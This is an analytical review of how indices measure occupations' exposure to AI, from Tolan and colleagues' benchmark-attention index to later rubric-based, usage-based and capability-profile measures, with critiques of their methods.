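An ability adds much to a score only if the job needs it and researchers work on it. Abilities for dealing with ideas meet both conditions. Tolan and colleagues broke down the scores of nine occupations, including doctors, clerks, waiters and truck drivers. They found that most of the exposure came through these abilities, especially comprehension, attention and search, and conceptualisation.

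The group contains six abilities, while the groups for people and things have four each, but its size does not explain the result. Even its smallest contributor, usually planning, often adds more than communication, the largest contributor among the people abilities. Vision adds very little despite heavy research on it, because few of the listed tasks are linked to it.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked the tasks themselves by research intensity. Inductive reasoning and reading instructions were near the top, while static strength and arm-hand steadiness were at the bottom. Selling also ranked low, as did planning other people's activities.

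The low contribution of people abilities partly reflects missing benchmarks. Metacognition is among the five abilities with the largest weights in most occupations, but no benchmark in the list requires it. It therefore adds nothing to the score, and its weight in step 3 leaves less for the abilities that do. As a result, a job that requires people to judge their own limits scores lower because of a gap in the benchmark list. Mind modelling has almost the same effect because its research intensity is near zero. This probably helps explain the low scores of waiters and shop salespersons, for whom people abilities have relatively large weights.

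An ability that every job needs to a similar degree raises all the scores without changing their order. Attention and search is close to this case. The weights that vary most between occupations are those for quantitative reasoning, which attracts a lot of research, and sensorimotor interaction, which attracts little. Much of the ranking may therefore reflect whether people work more with numbers or with their hands, which would fit a list with engineers and statisticians at the top and cleaners at the bottom.

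### Wages and inequality

Tolan and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed to AI. They plotted each occupation's exposure percentile against its average wage percentile in 12 EU countries, using the 2014 Structure of Earnings Survey. Doctors and engineers are high on both measures, and cleaners are low on both. Occupations in the middle of the wage distribution follow no clear pattern. Office clerks, for example, are highly exposed, while fishery workers are not.

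Economists have associated earlier computerisation with polarisation, in which machines took over middle-wage work and pushed workers towards better- or worse-paid jobs. Tolan and colleagues doubt that AI will have the same effect. They suggest that if AI replaces workers in exposed jobs, the losses would fall mainly on high earners, and income inequality could shrink. If it makes those workers more productive, their advantage could grow and inequality could widen. The index cannot show which outcome will occur, and both outcomes depend on firms adopting AI most in the occupations with the highest exposure scores.

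Tolan et al. consider assistance more likely, and they combine this view with the economist David Deming's finding that social and analytical skills complement each other in the labour market. If AI makes analytical work cheaper, customers may buy more of it. Firms would then need more workers for the parts AI cannot do, and people with both analytical and social abilities could earn more. Each step is plausible, but the last requires AI to stay weak at social abilities, and the evidence for that is mostly the lack of AI research on these abilities before 2019.

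Tolan and colleagues also caution about the wage result because the task data may leave out basic common sense, such as following a simple instruction or moving around a room without knocking things over. Nearly every job needs it, and it may be harder for a machine than some of the abilities on the list. Including it could change the scores, but it is hard to say by how much or for which jobs.

### From jobs back to benchmarks

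Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the same links in the opposite direction, to find which benchmarks researchers would have to work on for AI to affect a given job. They start with an occupation's task intensities, divide each one among the abilities the task needs, and add up the demand for each ability. A benchmark's demand is the average demand for the abilities it requires. For example, carrying loads at an intensity of 0.9 gives 0.3 each to sensorimotor interaction, navigation, and attention and search. If that were the only task, a benchmark that needs only navigation would have a demand of 0.3, and one that needs attention and vision would have a demand of 0.15, because the task doesn't need vision.

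To make 328 results readable, the team sorted the benchmarks into six clusters by the abilities they require: computer vision, language understanding, dialogue, common-sense inference, coordination and planning, and narratives and intentions. The results suggest that AI would affect office clerks if there were more research on extracting data, answering questions, understanding narratives and interacting socially. For the task of lifting or moving people, they suggest mainly research on planning and coordination, and much less on computer vision. This seems odd for such a physical task because the list contains few robotics benchmarks that could have ranked higher.

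Martínez-Plumed and colleagues see this as the main use of their model. They call the model prescriptive, meaning it can help people decide what AI research should focus on, whereas most work on automation tries to predict which jobs will disappear.

They then compared the demand for each benchmark with the research attention it receives. In the preprint's appendix, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report rank correlations for nine occupations, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlations range from 0.085 for marketing and public relations professionals to 0.142 for mining and construction labourers, with doctors at 0.103 and office clerks at 0.108. The team reports a similar mismatch generally across the 119 occupations, and answers "not yet" to the question in the paper's title, *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*

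A low correlation is weak evidence for that answer, because it compares research effort with work needs and does not measure whether AI can do the work. The calculation also keeps the correlations low. Two benchmarks that require the same abilities always have the same demand, however much research each attracts. ImageNet and Stanford Cars, for example, are both collections of photographs to classify, but ImageNet has over 400 times the research intensity. Even if researchers divided their effort among the 14 abilities exactly as employers wanted, differences like this would keep the correlation across benchmarks well below 1. Comparing effort and need for each ability would avoid this problem, but a mismatch would remain. There is much research on vision and little on the social abilities that most jobs require, although the strict rule for linking tasks to vision accounts for part of this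 mismatch.

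## How the index compares with others and how it has been revised

Tolan and colleagues had little evidence to check their ranking against, because few firms had yet brought AI into everyday work. They considered using the rate at which new job titles appear, but titles also change with regulation and social convention. Patent counts were also a poor check, because they vary between industries for reasons unrelated to innovation and don't show how good the patents are. The team therefore compared its ranking with three earlier indices of US occupations.

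### Three earlier indices

Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) used a rubric to collect crowd-sourced ratings of how suitable work tasks are for machine learning, then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation. These scores have a rank correlation of 0.307 with Tolan et al.'s index.

Michael Webb (2020) extracted pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents. An occupation scores high if the same pairs are common in its O*NET task descriptions. The correlation between Webb's scores and Tolan et al.'s index is 0.372.

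Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2018) fitted straight-line trends to progress on benchmarks collected by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They linked those benchmarks to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Their index is the closest in design to Tolan et al.'s and has the highest correlation with it, 0.455.

All three indices use US occupational codes. The team converted the scores to four-digit ISCO codes with a published conversion table, averaged them within each three-digit group, and turned the averages into percentiles. They do not mention weighting the averages by employment. If one occupation in a group scores 0.9 and employs a tenth of the workers, and another scores 0.3 and employs the rest, the plain average is 0.6 but the average worker's score is 0.36. Such errors usually weaken correlations, so the indices may agree somewhat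 more closely than the reported correlations show.

The agreement is still modest. Judging by the squared correlations, each of the other rankings accounts for only 9% to 21% of the variation in Tolan and colleagues' ranking. They stress that all three correlations are statistically significant, but with 119 occupations any correlation above about 0.3 would be.

The indices give similar results for cleaners, waiters, care workers and electrotechnology engineers, but drivers score much higher in Felten et al.'s index. Tolan et al. suggest this is because the Electronic Frontier Foundation's benchmarks mostly test perception, which driving needs, and because their own task list leaves out navigation. The second reason counts against their ranking, which gives heavy truck and bus drivers a score of 0.227. None of the 59 tasks is driving, so their index scores drivers only on the rest of their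 work.

Even a high correlation would be weak evidence that any of these indices is right. All four use O*NET data, so an error in O*NET can make them agree. Two indices would also correlate if both only separated desk work from manual work, even if neither contained useful information about AI. A low correlation doesn't refute an index either, because patents, expert ratings and research attention are different things.

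### The Joint Research Centre's updates

In June 2025 the Joint Research Centre presented the method to policymakers in a short brief, *Anticipating the impact of AI on occupations* (Dessart, Fernandez Macias and Gomez Gutierrez, 2025). The brief lists engineers, administration professionals and teachers among the occupations most affected by AI, and cleaners and construction labourers among those much less affected. This matches the 2021 ranking, although teachers' scores there range from 0.706 for primary and early childhood teachers to 0.899 for university teachers.

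"Impact" is too strong a word for what the index measures. The website Pulse-Z, for example, attributed the low scores of cleaners and builders to AI's difficulties with physical coordination and navigation. The scores reflect how little research attention such abilities attract, not how difficult they are for AI.

A full revision by Pablo Casas and five colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2021 article, followed in March 2026. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* extends the period covered from 2008–2018 to 2008–2024, adding the years when large language models came into wide use. The number of tasks rises from 59 to 108, occupations from 119 to 127, and benchmarks from 328 to 352. The net increase in benchmarks is small for a period in which researchers published many new tests of language models.

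Casas and colleagues find that the recent surge of AI research has mainly been about abilities for dealing with ideas, such as attention and search, comprehension, and logical reasoning. In the 2021 article, the shares of research on comprehension and quantitative reasoning had been falling. Nearly every job involves processing information and solving problems, and the team reports an "exponential increase" in exposure across all occupational categories. High-skilled occupations remain more exposed than elementary ones such as cleaning.

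The 2021 ranking could not have shown such an increase, because one occupation's percentile can rise only if another's falls. The scores behind the percentiles can all rise at once, even though they use research shares that add up to 1. Suppose every job gives comprehension a weight of 0.2 and vision a weight of 0.05. If a tenth of all research moved from vision to comprehension, every job's score would rise by 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.015. But a job's score can never exceed its largest ability weight, which is 0.2 in this example, so changes in research shares cannot make scores grow exponentially for long.

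Casas and colleagues do not give the unit in their abstract. They most likely let the counts grow with the field, either as raw numbers or relative to a starting year. If so, much of the increase may reflect the growth of AI research. In 2021, Tolan and colleagues cited an estimate that investment in AI research was doubling every one to two years. If mentions of every benchmark doubled every two years from 2008 to 2024, every occupation's exposure would rise 256-fold, even with no change in the jobs or the mix of research topics. The differences between occupations would then be more informative than the overall rise.

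### Task rubrics and records of use

Since 2023, most new indices have focused on language models and left out the ability layer. The most influential comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. In their rubric, a task scores 1 if a general-purpose language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if the model would also need additional software or the ability to process images, and 0 otherwise. People and GPT-4 both applied the rubric to O*NET tasks.

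If a job has ten equally weighted tasks, and two count as 1, five as 0.5 and three as 0, its score is 0.45. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) applies the rubric to Europe. Computing professionals and technicians rank highest, followed by legal, social and cultural professionals. Refuse workers and food preparation assistants rank lowest, as they do in Tolan et al.'s index.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) built its 2025 index from a different list of tasks. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, sampled tasks from the 29,753 in Poland's occupational classification and surveyed 1,640 workers. The index sorts occupations into four levels of exposure. Párraga Pérez (2025) summarises the results in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*: about 25% of workers worldwide have jobs with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the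 highest level.

Other researchers start from what people already do with AI. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft matched conversations with the Bing Copilot assistant to work activities. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic did the same in 2026 with conversations and software requests handled by the company's model, Claude, and called the result "observed exposure". According to IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory found little displacement overall but slower hiring of young workers.

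| Index | What a high score means | Main data | Occupations near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolan and colleagues | the work needs abilities that many AI researchers study | worker surveys, O*NET, mentions of benchmarks | engineers, computing professionals |
| Eloundou and colleagues | AI could halve the time many of the tasks take | O*NET tasks rated by people and GPT-4 | computing and legal professionals (European version) |
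| Gmyrek and colleagues | generative AI could automate many of the tasks | Polish task list, worker survey, expert review | clerical and digital occupations |
| *Working with AI* | people use Copilot for similar activities | Copilot conversations | computing, office support and sales occupations |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | people use Claude for tasks that AI could speed up | Claude conversations and software requests | programmers, customer service representatives |

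The rankings can differ widely, as they do for client information workers, a group that includes receptionists and call-centre staff. In 2021 their percentile was 0.412, below blacksmiths and toolmakers (0.504) and livestock farmers (0.471). In the ILO's index, clerical occupations like theirs are among the most exposed, and Massenkoff and McCrory rank customer service representatives near the top.

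The annotators' marks do not explain the gap, since the group's percentile rises only to 0.563 with fewer marks and 0.580 with more, still around the middle. A likelier reason is that the work involves dealing with people as well as language, and the 2018 data show almost no research on some of the social abilities. A task rubric avoids this problem because a chatbot can get credit for answering a customer's question even if no one has published a benchmark for social interaction.

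The indices disagree about doctors in a different way. Tolan et al. put them at 0.714, and GPT-4's ratings under Eloundou et al.'s rubric give general paediatricians 0.48, also above the average of 0.345. But in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) give paediatricians only 0.05 in one version of their index. They had AI models split each task into parts and rate it by the part that takes up most of the time. Under this rule, which Tolan et al.'s averaging lacks, AI help with the notes does not make a task exposed if the lengthiest part is examining a child in person.

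### How design choices change the results

Mouchel and colleagues rebuilt the language-model index with seven openly available AI models to see which design choices matter most. The largest difference from Eloundou et al.'s results came from tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software or image processing. Eloundou et al. count such a task as half exposed. With that value, 36.2 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. Counting these tasks as 0 lowers the number to 5.5 million, and counting them as 1 raises it to 74.1 million. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right value, because it depends on how much weight to give software that does not yet exist.

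Scores also depend on which AI model is used. With the same rubric and background information, the seven models produced average scores between 0.205 and 0.369. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) found a larger gap; average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between AI models that applied the same rubric.

Comparing a rubric with records of use is a better test than comparing two rubrics, but measures based on those records are not always independent of the rubric. Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as exposed only if Claude has handled it at least 100 times and its score on Eloundou et al.'s rubric is at least 0.5. Their measure therefore leaves out any use of Claude for tasks rated 0 on the rubric, which makes it agree more closely with the rubric.

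Mouchel and colleagues removed this advantage by looking only at tasks that passed the rubric's filter. They calculated the chance that a task with recorded use has a higher score than one without, counting ties as half. Random scores would give 0.5, and Eloundou et al.'s gave 0.543. The rubric can thus help identify tasks that are unsuitable for AI, but it is little help in predicting which of the remaining tasks people use Claude for.

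A 2026 study by Rai found that two popular exposure indices largely relabel cognitive work. Such an index would rank occupations by how much thinking they involve and add little information about AI.

Tolan et al.'s index avoids the problem that Yin and colleagues identified, because people rather than AI models linked the tasks to abilities. A different panel of annotators might still have chosen different links. Rai's criticism could well apply, because much of the 2021 ranking seems to reflect whether people work with numbers or with their hands. In their abstracts, neither Yin and colleagues nor Rai mentions a test of Tolan et al.'s index. A simple test would be to rank the 119 occupations by their intellectual tasks alone. If the order hardly changed, the 328 benchmarks would add very little.

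### Measuring capability instead of attention

Several newer projects also link AI tests to human abilities, but they measure what AI systems can do. *Benchmarking the Future of Work* links progress on benchmarks to 52 human abilities, and those abilities to occupations. *The OECD AI exposure measure* links the organisation's indicators of AI capability to occupations. It finds that some jobs are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision, a difference that a single ranking does not show.

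In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, including José Hernández-Orallo, published the closest successor to Tolan et al.'s method, *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They used AI systems' results on benchmarks instead of mentions of the benchmarks. They began with 18 capabilities and about 19,500 test questions from 22 benchmarks. Two AI models rated the demands of every question, using rubrics like those of Zhou and colleagues. The team dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight, because many of them tended to be needed for the same questions.

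A statistical model then estimated each system's level on the eight capabilities from the questions it got right and wrong. For example, if a system answers most questions correctly until the planning demand reaches level 3, the model estimates a limit on its planning ability. The team first tested the method on 20 simulated systems with known capabilities. The correlation between true and estimated levels averaged 0.84 across the eight capabilities. Because the simulation used the same assumptions as the estimation, this result shows that the method is internally consistent but does not test whether it can predict performance at work.

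Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six were strong on factual knowledge, language and social cognition, but weaker on planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. The social cognition result conflicts with Tolan et al.'s expectation that AI was unlikely to affect abilities for dealing with people in the near future. However, the tests were mostly text, and Prunty and colleagues warn that a model can pass such tests by matching patterns from its training data. They also do not assume that levels are equivalent across capabilities, which makes comparisons between capabilities less certain.

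To link work activities to capabilities, the team surveyed employees instead of having researchers mark the links. The 410 people whose answers passed the quality checks each chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, they picked five capabilities and divided 100 points among them. The points record differences in importance that yes-or-no links would miss. Planning, factual knowledge, working memory, language and practical know-how scored high for almost every activity.

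Prunty and colleagues combine an activity's needs with a system's capability levels using a weighted geometric mean, which penalises weaknesses more than Tolan et al.'s ordinary average does. If an activity needs two capabilities equally and a system's levels are 9 and 1, the ordinary average is 5 and the geometric mean is 3. Users can also change the formula so that the weakest capability decides the result, which would suit a job like surgery.

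Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for all 18 activities, and the order of the systems changed little between activities. This is partly because the activities need similar capabilities, which is also why the occupations' scores are close together in Tolan et al.'s index. Research, administration and data analysis were the best candidates for AI when the team also considered how important each activity is to people's jobs.

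These scores are not probabilities of success. The employees rated how important a capability is, not how much of it the work demands, and a capability can be essential even when the work requires only a level that any system reaches. People may also overlook abilities they use without noticing, and they seldom chose metacognition or spatial reasoning. The team tested the AI models without the tools and external memory that many workplace systems now have, so the scores may understate what those systems can do. The survey covers six broad areas of work, so it cannot replace the ranking of 119 occupations.
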